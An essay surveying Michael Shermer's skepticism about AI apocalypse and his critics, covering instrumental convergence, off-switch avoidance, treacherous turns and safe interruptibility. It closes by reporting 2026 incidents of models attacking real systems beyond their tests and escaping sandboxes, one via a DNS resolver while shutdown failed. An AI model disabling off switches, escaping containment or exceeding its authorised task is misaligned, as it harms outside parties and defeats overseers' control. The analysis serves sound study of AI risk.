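# Michael Shermer's Skepticism About AI Apocalypse Fears

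## Who is Michael Shermer, and what does he believe about AI risk?

Michael Shermer (born 1954) is an American science writer and historian of science. In 1991 he completed a doctorate at Claremont Graduate University and co-founded the Skeptics Society, which publishes *Skeptic*, a magazine that investigates pseudoscience and supernatural claims. He wrote a monthly column for *Scientific American* from April 2001 to January 2019, and he hosts a podcast, The Michael Shermer Show. Much of his work is about why people, even clever people, hold beliefs that the evidence does not support. Since the mid-2010s he has treated the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity as one of those beliefs. He thinks AI will not, or very likely will not, wipe out humanity.

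In this debate, an existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to bring the subject to public attention. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Speed alone could put such an AI far ahead of us. In the July 2024 Skeptic essay *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, Shermer quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's calculation that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

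Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, which is hard because people leave most of what they want unspoken. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport as fast as possible. The passenger may arrive covered in vomit and in legal trouble because the car hit pedestrians. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer shows the same mistake on a vast scale. This imagined AI is told to make paperclips, uses up its raw materials and then turns everything else within reach, including people, into more paperclips. It bears no malice toward people, but it has great power and its goal gives it no reason to stop.

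### Early doubts, and protopia

Shermer at first doubted AI itself. In 2006, introducing *Skeptic*'s readers to *A.I. Gone Awry*, an attack on the field by the computer scientist Peter Kassan, he remarked that human-level AI appeared to be "off in the distant future". Five years later he spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York. The Singularity is the moment when machine intelligence so far exceeds ours that nobody can foresee what follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045.

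Shermer wrote in *In the Year 9595* (2012) that he left the summit "at once both inspired and skeptical". He distrusted prophets who predict that the greatest event in history will happen in their own lifetimes. He also thought the science was far from ready, because researchers had mapped a roundworm's whole nervous system and still could not explain how the worm "thinks". He estimated that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". Still, Nikola Danaylov remembered him as one of the most optimistic speakers there in *Michael Shermer* (2012), the page for a podcast interview recorded soon afterwards.

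In 2012, Shermer criticized the hope that machines would deliver immortality. Three years later, he addressed fears of AI too, in his answer to the online salon Edge's annual question for scientists and writers, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He argued that the hopeful and the fearful make the same error, a false analogy between human nature and computer nature. Evolution gave people emotions as shortcuts for thinking. We feel hungry instead of calculating calories, and jealous instead of working out the genetic loss from raising another man's child. Nobody has designed such feelings into computers, so he thought it "will never occur to them" to turn against us.

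Shermer instead expected protopia, a word that *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly coined for a future that gets slightly better each year, "just a micro amount". He used his own cars as an example. His first, a 1966 Ford Mustang, had power steering, power brakes and air conditioning, all fairly advanced for the time, and every car he had owned since was a little smarter and safer. He had just exchanged a 2010 Ford Flex for the 2014 model, which looked almost identical from the outside but had dozens of small improvements inside. The flying car that people imagined in the 1950s never came. By 2024, Shermer had replaced the Mustang example with a list of some two dozen improvements to cars, from rack-and-pinion steering through seat belts and air bags to automatic emergency braking.

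Shermer also borrowed Kelly's reason for thinking that small steps add up to progress. A stone hammer can be used to build a house or kill a man, but Kelly counts having that new choice as a good in itself, enough to tip the balance very slightly toward good. This argument is about averages over many tools and many years, so it carries less weight against an existential threat, where a single loss would leave no later gains to offset it. Kelly's other example in the same essay fits protopia rather badly. Going back through old magazines, he found that forecasters had expected the Web to be better television and had missed that users would make most of the content themselves. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts, including a forecast of steady small steps.

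### The articles of 2017

Shermer gave AI fears a whole *Scientific American* column in early 2017. It went online in February as *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* and into the March issue under the title *Apocalypse A.I.* He opened with warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, described the paperclip maximizer, and offered four reasons for doubt:

- Every doomsday story depends on a long chain of ifs, and the story collapses if any one of them fails.
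- AI has developed much more slowly than its promoters predicted, which leaves time to build in checks.
- The stories rest on the false analogy with human minds that he had described in 2015.
- A machine that "wants" to make paperclips would need emotions, and would then have to reckon with punishment from us.

Shermer ended by citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". One commenter on his website, who didn't believe Bostrom's argument either, complained that Shermer had avoided it and might not have read the book.

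Shermer followed this with a longer article that year in *Skeptic*, in a special section called "Artificial Intelligence Danger". The article is titled "Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?" on the magazine's contents page and "Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat" in the Pocketmags digital edition. Shermer starts by listing earlier alarms, including nuclear war, overpopulation, asteroid strikes, ISIS, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump, and remarks that "existential" usually conveys a threat to "our country, civilization, or species". That is a much looser standard than Bostrom's, which Shermer quotes a few paragraphs later. Few people ever thought ISIS could end the human species, so listing such cases alongside nuclear war makes the record of failed prophecies look longer than it is under Bostrom's definition.

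The magazine also printed views other than its publisher's. In the same issue, Matthew Graves (2017) argued in *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* that a general problem-solver with slightly wrong goals could become "a uniquely risky adversary". Kassan, whose earlier attack on AI Shermer had introduced, disagreed, doubting that real machine intelligence would ever exist.

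Kassan's argument in *Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis* depends on two meanings of "artificial". Artificial light is real light produced by other means, while artificial grass only resembles grass. He argues that the founders of AI set out in 1956 to synthesize intelligence, but their successors have mostly simulated it. He thinks true synthesis may be "all but impossible", like landing a crew on the sun, or merely very unlikely, like an elevator to a satellite in geostationary orbit. He does not call it impossible in principle, like a perpetual motion machine.

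Kassan's own examples weaken his argument as a reason not to worry about AI. People play football on artificial grass, and he grants that a chess program beat the world champion. Whether a machine is dangerous depends on what it can do. Graves therefore defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems and achieve goals, and by that definition a good enough simulation would work as well as the real thing. Shermer's views were close to Kassan's in 2006 and 2012. In 2017 he still thought progress was slow, but he mainly made a separate argument, that a very capable AI would have no motive to harm anyone.

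### Utopians and dystopians

In the *Skeptic* article Shermer also renamed the two camps. The optimists, whom he had called "proponents" of AI in his Edge answer, became AI utopians, with Kurzweil as the chief example. The pessimists, whom he had confusingly called "AI skeptics", became AI dystopians, among them Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most AI scientists, he wrote, are neither, and spend their time making machines "incrementally smarter". He repeated the sentence in 2024 but cited no survey either time. Shermer himself told an interviewer, "I'm an AI optimist," in an undated Lifeboat Foundation piece, *Why Pessimistic Predictions For Future of AI May be More Hype*, and added that the pessimists had no good arguments.

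In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2017, Torres replied to the *Skeptic* article and called the division a false dichotomy. Kurzweil, the model utopian, has expressed serious concern about existential risk from superintelligence. Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky have all described how an aligned superintelligence could create a better world than anyone has imagined. Torres holds both views, expecting "doom" by default but a brighter future than ever if people solve the control problem.

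The objection is sound, as Shermer's own quotations show. To present Russell as a dystopian, he quotes Russell's comparison of unlimited intelligence with unlimited energy: "Both seem wonderful until one thinks of the possible risks." Russell is making a conditional forecast, in which the result depends on whether alignment succeeds. The label fits some people better, such as Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone dies. But even his forecast is conditional on present circumstances, in which he thinks work on alignment lags far behind work on capability. Sorting people by mood hides these conditions and leaves out what they disagree about, which is how hard alignment will be and whether anyone will manage it in time.

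Shermer still used both labels in 2024, but his description of the dystopians had become more accurate. In 2015 he said they feared "malevolent computers and robots". In 2017 he described both a malevolent AI and an amoral one that destroys us inadvertently. In 2024 he told readers to forget the Hollywood version and described only the amoral one.

### The essay of 2024

*Skeptic* put the protopia essay online on 26 July 2024. Since 2017, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky had published his *Time* article, and more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Shermer now gave "at least seven good reasons" for doubt, up from four. The table shows where each argument appears in the *Skeptic* essay, the Edge answer and the *Scientific American* column.

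| Argument | 2015 | March 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine minds are a false analogy | Main argument | Third reason | First reason |
| Fear of a takeover projects "alpha-male" psychology onto machines | – | Within the third | Second |
| Wanting anything requires feelings | – | Fourth | Third |
| An AI with moral emotions would also learn cooperation and altruism | – | – | Fourth |
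| Progress is gradual, so people will have time to act | Gradual progress only | Second | Fifth and seventh |
| The doom story needs humans and an AI that are both brilliant and foolish | – | – | Sixth |
| History has produced neither utopia nor apocalypse | Yes | Closing line | Seventh |
| Catastrophe needs a long chain of ifs | – | First | After the seventh |

Only two of the seven reasons are new to this series: the argument about moral emotions, and the one about brilliance and foolishness, which he takes from a 2018 book by the psychologist Steven Pinker. He had used the rest before, though he sometimes split one earlier reason into two. More tellingly, in 2024 he dropped his 2017 claim that AI was developing much more slowly than predicted, along with the computer scientist Andrew Ng's quip that worrying about it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also gave no estimate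 like the "centuries" of 2012. He now argued that human-level AI would arrive gradually enough for people to keep control of it, rather than that it was far away.

Shermer's headline claim became more cautious between 2017 and 2024. His 2017 *Skeptic* title included the phrase "Not an Existential Threat", and Torres objected that nobody could make so strong a statement. The corresponding heading in 2024 is "Why AI is Very Likely Not an Existential Threat". Shermer does not explain the change, but it is smaller than it looks because he had already quoted the roboticist Alan Winfield's verdict, in his *Scientific American* column, that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". He became bolder on another point. In 2015 he wrote that technologies "rarely, if ever" lead to utopian or dystopian societies, but in 2024 he called it "a fact of history" that they never do.

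The larger change is that he now names dangers he thinks worth discussing. He recommends a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, in which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside describe four:

- **Malicious use:** people turn AI to bioterrorism, propaganda, censorship or surveillance.
- **AI race:** competition pushes armies and companies to deploy systems too quickly and hand over control to them.
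- **Organizational risks:** a laboratory with a poor safety culture has its own Chernobyl, or lets a dangerous system leak or be stolen.
- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems whose goals drift, or which seek power or practise deception.

Shermer offers the list as an example of "measured caution", then introduces his seven reasons with "nevertheless". But most of the seven concern what an AI would want, and they have little bearing on a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to design a pathogen. He mentions terrorists only once, as people who might program harmful emotions into a machine. He sets that risk aside as "a human nature problem, not a computer nature issue", but this distinction would not make a pathogen any less deadly.

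The entry on rogue AIs is even harder to reconcile with his argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that seeking power might sometimes be "instrumentally rational" for an AI, meaning useful for achieving its other goals. A few paragraphs later, Shermer writes that without evolved drives "it will likely never occur to AIs" to act against us. He could accept both claims by treating rogue AI as a danger short of extinction, but he does not say so.

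## Would an AI ever want to harm us?

Shermer is calm mainly because he thinks an AI would have no motive to hurt anyone. He argues this partly from evolutionary psychology and partly by quoting Pinker, the science writer Michael Chorost and the philosopher Peter Singer. Their arguments are best judged separately because some contradict each other.

### Emotions and evolution

In his 2024 Skeptic essay, Shermer explains why people needed the emotional shortcuts he had described in 2015. A baby's skull must fit through its mother's pelvis, which limits how many neurons the skull can hold, and calculating the odds of danger takes too long. Natural selection therefore gave our ancestors anger to make them fight back, fear to make them retreat and disgust to make them expel what was bad for them. He argues that AIs will not need these shortcuts, so engineers have no reason to build them in.

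The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel put the point more strongly in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015). He wrote that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive, or more exactly to reproduce, and that a computer does not mind if someone switches it off. If he is right, people could always stop a dangerous machine.

Torres replied that AI safety researchers constantly warn one another against projecting human traits onto machines. They worry partly because an AI's mind could be so unlike ours that nobody could predict what it would do. Graves added that an AI without human aggression would probably lack human empathy, fairness and respect too. A person who lost both anger and conscience would not obviously be safer company. Shermer's argument works against the Terminator, but by 2024 he had told his own readers to forget the Terminator. The author Robert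 Wright has since questioned the contrast between evolved and artificial minds, likening the training of current AI systems to evolution in an August 2026 episode of Shermer's show, Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*

### "Alpha-male" psychology

Shermer takes his next argument from Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. Despots and serial killers, he argues, got their goals from natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in humans. People who expect an intelligent machine to overthrow its masters are therefore projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

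Pinker developed the point in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, adapted in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize our cattle. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that we mistakenly assume intelligence and social dominance always go together because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain dominance.

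The critics accept most of this. Torres wrote that no serious AI expert fears an evil or alpha-male machine. Bostrom starts from almost the same premise as Pinker, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. So Shermer's point that intelligence alone does not imply a wish to dominate still stands. Shermer was still discussing the question with Pinker in November 2026, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

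But if goals are separate from intelligence, a very intelligent machine could have a harmful goal as easily as a harmless one. Pinker's principle is consistent with both the shmoo and the paperclip maximizer, and is no reason to expect either.

### How a paperclip maximizer comes into conflict with people

The critics' main argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead capable agents to the same sub-goals, such as getting resources and staying switched on. One example of such an agent is an AI that always picks the plan with the highest expected number of paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed the argument.

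1. **It seeks resources.** Paperclips take metal, energy and machinery. A plan that obtains more of these produces more paperclips, so it scores higher.
2. **It protects itself.** Suppose the AI can make a million paperclips a day for 1,000 days, and there is a one-in-ten chance that its operators will switch it off at the start. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 900 million paperclips. If it spends a day disabling the switch, it can expect 999 million. It disables the switch, though it has no fear of death.
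3. **It protects its goal.** If the operators changed its goal to making staples, it would make few paperclips. Plans that prevent the change score higher.
4. **It comes into conflict with people.** People own the metal, use the energy and control the switch. Plans that get around them score higher, and harm to them does not affect the score.

The AI seeks resources and protects itself and its goal whether it is making paperclips, making staples or curing cancer. Shermer's 2024 essay quotes part of this argument from the filmmaker James Barrat, who says that an AI would want energy and would "not want to be turned off", because it could not then finish its task. Shermer later answers that AIs lack our evolved drives, but Barrat derives the AI's wish to stay on from its task, not from evolution.

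Modest goals help less than one might expect. Graves imagines telling an AI to put a single strawberry on a plate and then stop. An AI that maximizes its chance of success can always raise that chance, for example by seizing the world's computers to check that the strawberry is really there. Engineers could build an AI that stops once its chance of success is good enough, but it might create a second AI that maximizes, since that would be an effective way to reach the threshold.

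The argument still depends on a machine that chooses plans by maximizing a score, has an open-ended goal and is capable enough to act on it. The training that shapes current systems doesn't guarantee a machine of this kind. Graves also allows that agents with ambitious goals need not clash if they care about each other's welfare, or if they are so evenly matched that trade serves them better than force.

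### Does wanting require feeling?

Chorost argues in *The Philosophical Argument Against A.I. Killing Us All* (Slate, 2016) that we are safe whether or not an AI has feelings. An AI without feelings cannot want anything, so it will neither attack people nor fight back when they resist. One with feelings will face rewards and punishments, including punishments from us, and will have to develop a humanlike moral sense to survive. By the time it can imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, it will know that doing so is wrong.

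Chorost's example of a machine without wants is AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo took no pleasure in winning and didn't know it was playing a game. But this example supports his opponents, because AlphaGo needed no feelings to beat a person who was using all his skill to stop it.

Torres made the same objection with other machines. A bulldozer will wreck a city if someone wedges its throttle forward with a shoe. A heat-seeking missile, an example he borrowed from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, needs no emotions to hit its target. The missile is the better comparison because it changes course when its target does. "Wanting" can mean feeling a desire or acting to bring something about. Chorost shows at most that computers do not feel desires, but a machine can be dangerous merely by acting as if it had them.

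Chorost's claim about moral learning is more interesting, because engineers do train AI systems with rewards. Graves explains why such training may fail. A trainer might press a reward button whenever the AI behaves well, hoping it will come to care about the trainer's satisfaction, but the training favors whatever gets the button pressed. A weak AI gets the most reward by cooperating, while one strong enough to take the button by force could get more by doing so.

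Graves's other difficulty is that examples never settle which rule a learner has picked up. If an AI is trained only on photographs of cats, we can't tell from the photographs whether it will count a cartoon cat as a cat. Similarly, an AI that behaves well under supervision may have learned not to hurt people, or only not to get caught. Punishment also requires someone strong enough to punish the AI. Chorost assumes "a world dominated by humans", but the dispute is about whether humans would stay dominant.

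Chorost also contradicts Pinker. He thinks machines would acquire feelings only by evolving, and suggests sealing robots inside a large spaceship with conditions harsh enough to destroy the failures. Pinker attributes the human urge to dominate rivals to the same process, natural selection. Shermer quotes both men with approval and does not mention the conflict. Shermer's warning against a false analogy also counts against Chorost, who expects a machine to learn right from wrong much as people do.

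Torres called the claim about feelings "perhaps the most egregious error" in Shermer's 2017 article. Shermer quoted the same sentence from Chorost in his 2024 essay without naming Torres or Graves, although his own magazine had published Graves's article. He does not appear to have answered Torres in print.

### The escalator of reason

Singer's "escalator of reason" is a metaphor for how argument can carry people further than they meant to go. Chorost illustrates it with a small tribe. If I claim more nuts than you, you will ask why, and I will need a better reason than "because." You can then test my reason on other cases, including the chief's larger share. Chorost sees the same process over centuries, as abolitionists prepared the way for suffragettes, who prepared the way for gay-rights activists.

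Chorost applies Singer's idea, which was not about AI, to machines. He argues that they would have to bargain for goods in an economy run by people, and would meet resistance if they behaved badly. Shermer reasonably asks why an AI's moral emotions, if it developed any, would not include cooperativeness and altruism.

AIs might come to care about others as they become more intelligent, but Shermer needs a reason to expect it. Chorost's escalator argument starts with a species that already has moral intuitions, which reasoning then extends to more individuals. He does not show that reasoning could produce concern for others in a mind that had none. Pinker's principle that being smart is not the same as wanting power also implies that being smart is not the same as wanting to be good. Some philosophers hold that anyone who truly understood a moral truth would be motivated by it, and if they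 are right, reasoning might lead machines to morality too. But Torres points out that after more than 2,500 years, philosophers hardly agree on which values are correct.

The point about bargaining is stronger, but it depends on how much machines need people. Torres compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site. The builders don't hate the ants, but they want houses, and the ants can neither offer them anything nor resist their bulldozers. Humans have been on the escalator longer than any other species, and they still build on ant colonies. Chorost cites the science fiction writer Ramez Naam, who observed that even a superintelligence would need chip factories, which are complicated and expensive to build. That gives people bargaining power as long as machines depend on them, but less as machines take over the work.

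### Can an AI be brilliant and foolish at once?

Pinker thinks the paperclip story refutes itself, as do similar stories in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to maximize happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that people clever enough to build such a machine would not give it control of the universe without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to transmute elements would not make such basic mistakes about what people meant. He considers balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence itself.

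This is probably the best of the five arguments, and the behavior of language models partly supports it. Someone who asks a current chatbot for the quickest way to the airport does not need to tell it to avoid pedestrians. Torres feared that getting an AI's values 90 percent right might be no better than dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since people's values differ by more than that and they mostly manage to live together. He would presumably reply that no person has a superintelligence's power.

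But Pinker confuses not understanding human wishes with not being motivated by them. A con man understands his victim's wishes and uses that understanding to take the victim's money. People know that a taste for sweetness evolved to guide them to calories, and they drink diet soda anyway. Graves's AI could know exactly what its trainer wanted and still take the button, because its training had made it care about the button. In such a story, people make the mistake when they set or train the goal. An AI that later noticed the mistake would have no reason to correct it, and instrumental convergence implies that it would have a reason to prevent anyone else from correcting it.

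A machine can also excel at a task while missing something obvious about it. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, describes an AI that became superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a maze. The AI apparently never learned that a box pushed into a corner stays there, which every human player soon notices.

Pinker also argues that people would not be so foolish. Häggström recalls that Pinker's advice at a 2017 panel in Brussels was "don't build such stupid systems!" Pinker said much the same in a 2019 email answering a later attack by Torres, printed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that nobody would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips. That is no doubt true, but Häggström answers that giving an AI the right goals is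 difficult and full of subtle traps, so careful engineers could get it wrong without noticing.

### Harm without malice in 2026

Recent incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allow a partial test of these arguments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave them access.

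One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real security company's database. Along the way it looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. Getting money was a small example of an instrumental sub-goal, because the model's task seemed to require it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

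Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems around them were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done.

These results do not fit Chorost's dilemma well. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5 has feelings. If it has none, then a machine without feelings worked around obstacles for hours and harmed strangers. If it has some, then training with rewards did not teach it to leave those strangers alone. The results also weaken the case for Pinker's confidence in testing, because Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this serious.

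Other findings support Shermer. The models showed no drive to dominate anyone, and some tried to stop the task. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. But in similar reruns, Mythos 5 usually continued despite stronger hints that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned, it was also more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

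These cases show that an AI can do real damage without malice, by pursuing the task it was given. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could cause human extinction. The models were following orders to attack something, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, and none of them resisted being switched off. A paperclip maximizer would have to keep its goal against people's wishes and be powerful enough to defeat their attempts to stop it.

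## Would people have time to notice and stop it?

Shermer expects that even if an AI threatened people, they would see the danger coming and reprogram the machine or turn it off. He argues this partly from the low odds that a long series of events would all happen, and partly from history.

### A chain of ifs

In 2017 and again in 2024, Shermer quoted the roboticist Alan Winfield, who wrote in 2014 that catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn:

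1. We build an AI equal to a human.
2. That AI gains a full understanding of how it works.
3. It improves itself into a superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or from malice.
5. We fail to pull the plug.

The chance that all five ifs come true is the product of their individual chances. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. At 80 percent each it is about 33 percent, and at 90 percent it is about 59 percent. So a chain of five ifs can be a remote possibility or more likely than not. Winfield gave no figures in the passage Shermer quotes, and his verdict of "improbable" depends entirely on how likely he thought each if was.

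Anyone estimating the chance of each link also has to assume that the earlier links have already happened. By the fifth link, where people fail to unplug the computer, it is a superintelligence that has begun gathering resources, so the chance of failure might be much higher than the 1 percent someone might give for a dangerous computer in general. A reader named Simon, commenting on Shermer's column, thought the first two links were one, because it would be hard to hide from a human-level AI how it works.

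The result also depends on how many steps one divides the story into. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a two-step forecast by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. People build computers with at least human intelligence, and those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent. These two steps cover roughly the same events as Winfield's first three links. If each step has a 50 percent chance, two steps give 25 percent and three give 12.5 percent, for much the same outcome. Dividing a rescue into steps can make it look unlikely too. People must notice the danger, agree that it is real, have a switch that works and use it soon enough. If each of these has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all four is only 41 percent.

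Winfield's chain is also only one route to disaster. Human engineers could improve the AI, in which case it would not need to understand itself. People could also misuse a much weaker system. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a 2022 study showing that an AI designed to find medicines could easily be turned to generating thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. That system met none of Winfield's five conditions. Chemical weapons would probably not kill everyone, but any other route that could would add to the total risk. Two independent routes with a 3 percent chance each give a total of about 6 percent.

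Winfield did not think people could ignore the subject. The Guardian's index page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014) summed up his article as "We need to be cautious, but can maintain control". In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) objected to worrying about superintelligence at the expense of real dangers such as climate change and bioterrorism, and compared it to worrying about the misuse of faster-than-light travel. The comparison was unfair even then, because known physics rules out faster-than-light travel, while the human brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible. It looks worse now that several large companies are trying to build such an AI.

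### Would there be warning signs?

By 2024 Shermer had stopped calling AI's progress slow and instead called it gradual. In the Skeptic essay he discussed Bostrom's "treacherous turn" and predicted that it would come "with road signs", early enough for people to intervene. He expected that if an AI developed an unforeseen motive, people would have time to reprogram it.

This misses the point of Bostrom's phrase. A treacherous turn happens when an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so, like Graves's AI with the reward button. Until then, it would look just like a safe AI. Researchers have some ways to check for hidden goals, such as reading the "chain of thought" in which a model works through a problem. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's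 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

Yudkowsky worries about speed. He imagines a mind a million times faster than ours, which would live through a millennium in about eight and a half hours. Torres calculated that a simulated human brain could complete a PhD, which takes people more than eight years, in under five minutes. Yudkowsky claimed only that a mind that fast is physically possible, not that someone will build one soon. It might still have to act slowly, because a factory takes months to build however quickly its designer thinks. But an AI that works through software, by hacking or trading, would face few such delays.

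In reply to the argument from gradual progress, Torres argued that AI differs from technologies such as cars because AIs can design better AIs. Each new system could then be better at designing the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first improved system takes a year to produce, the next six months and the one after that three months. If the times keep halving, any number of generations will fit into two years. If improvements get harder to find and each takes twice as long as the last, the fourth generation alone will take eight years. Torres admitted that nobody knows how likely an intelligence explosion is.

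Recent progress has been fast even with people in charge of it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best AI score on Tier 4, its hardest tier, was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Two months later OpenAI placed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its "High" tier for AI self-improvement, according to a headline that ran beside EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

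A mathematics score does not measure the ability to escape human control, and these gains came through a series of models that people could test one at a time. To that extent Shermer was right about small steps, but they can follow one another quickly. Anyone who planned in July 2025 to add safeguards when AI became good at research mathematics would have had 14 months to do it.

### Checkpoints

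Swoboda and colleagues examine a more general version of Shermer's argument, which they call "checkpoints for intervention." Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. At each point they could decide otherwise. Pinker's version, the shortest, is not to build a doomsday computer in the first place.

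The paper argues that the later checkpoints are unconvincing. A superintelligence would not need anyone to give it money or weapons if it could trade on financial markets, persuade people to help it and break into military networks. It could prepare for a shutdown by copying itself to many places, or by making power grids and banks so dependent on it that turning it off would cause chaos. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which already includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion. Better planning does not guarantee victory against opponents who start out controlling all the power stations. But anyone who argues that an off switch would make even a superintelligence safe has to accept the definition too.

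Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint, deciding whether to build the AI, is more promising. It works only if people can recognize a dangerous AI before they finish it and can agree to stop. The researchers doubt both conditions, because new models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and because competition rewards companies for playing down the risks. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for.

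### The "big red button"

Shermer's 2017 column quotes Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI takeover and "go about turning these computers off". Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 Schmidt had come to consider AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

Shermer also reassured readers that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had developed an off switch known as the "big red button". The phrase comes from work on a problem with off switches, which is that an AI may learn to prevent people from interrupting it, or learn to seek interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for ways to train an AI without it learning either behavior. This safeguard came partly from the people Shermer was criticizing. Laurent Orseau worked at DeepMind, but Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's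 Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and both also list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that an AI that learns by collecting rewards can have the same reason to protect itself as the paperclip maximizer. If it expects penalties instead, it does better by shutting itself down. In one of the paper's simple test worlds, the AI gets the highest reward by stepping on a button that prevents it from being interrupted.

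Orseau and Armstrong's solution depends on how the AI learns. A delivery robot might have a short route worth 10 points and a long one worth 8, with an operator who stops it on the short route half the time, leaving it with nothing. A learning method called Sarsa learns from what actually happens next, including interruptions, so it comes to value the short route at 5 points and learns to avoid the operator by taking the long one. Q-learning values each move by the best that could follow it, so it still values the short route at 10 points and keeps taking it, whether or not the operator steps in.

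The paper proves that Q-learning is already safe in this sense and that Sarsa needs only a small change. It also shows that even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power can be made safe to interrupt, at least in worlds without chance events. This supports Shermer's skepticism, because it means great intelligence does not by itself rule out a working off switch. But *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safe unmodified, though a simple change sometimes fixes them. Developers mostly use methods from that family to train language models with rewards. The proofs also concern what an AI learns from being interrupted, so they are less reassuring about an AI that works out in advance how an off switch would affect its plans.

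### The pauses at OpenAI

Events at OpenAI in 2026 tested Schmidt's question in practice. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that in July thousands of the company's AI agents got out of their sandbox, a test environment closed off from the internet, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, moved to shut it down, then paused training for two weeks.

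In August the company announced stricter rules. Its monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to stop the run at once, Fortune reported.

The rules failed about a month later. On 20 September, a research model was working on a search task without internet access. It found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, which turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

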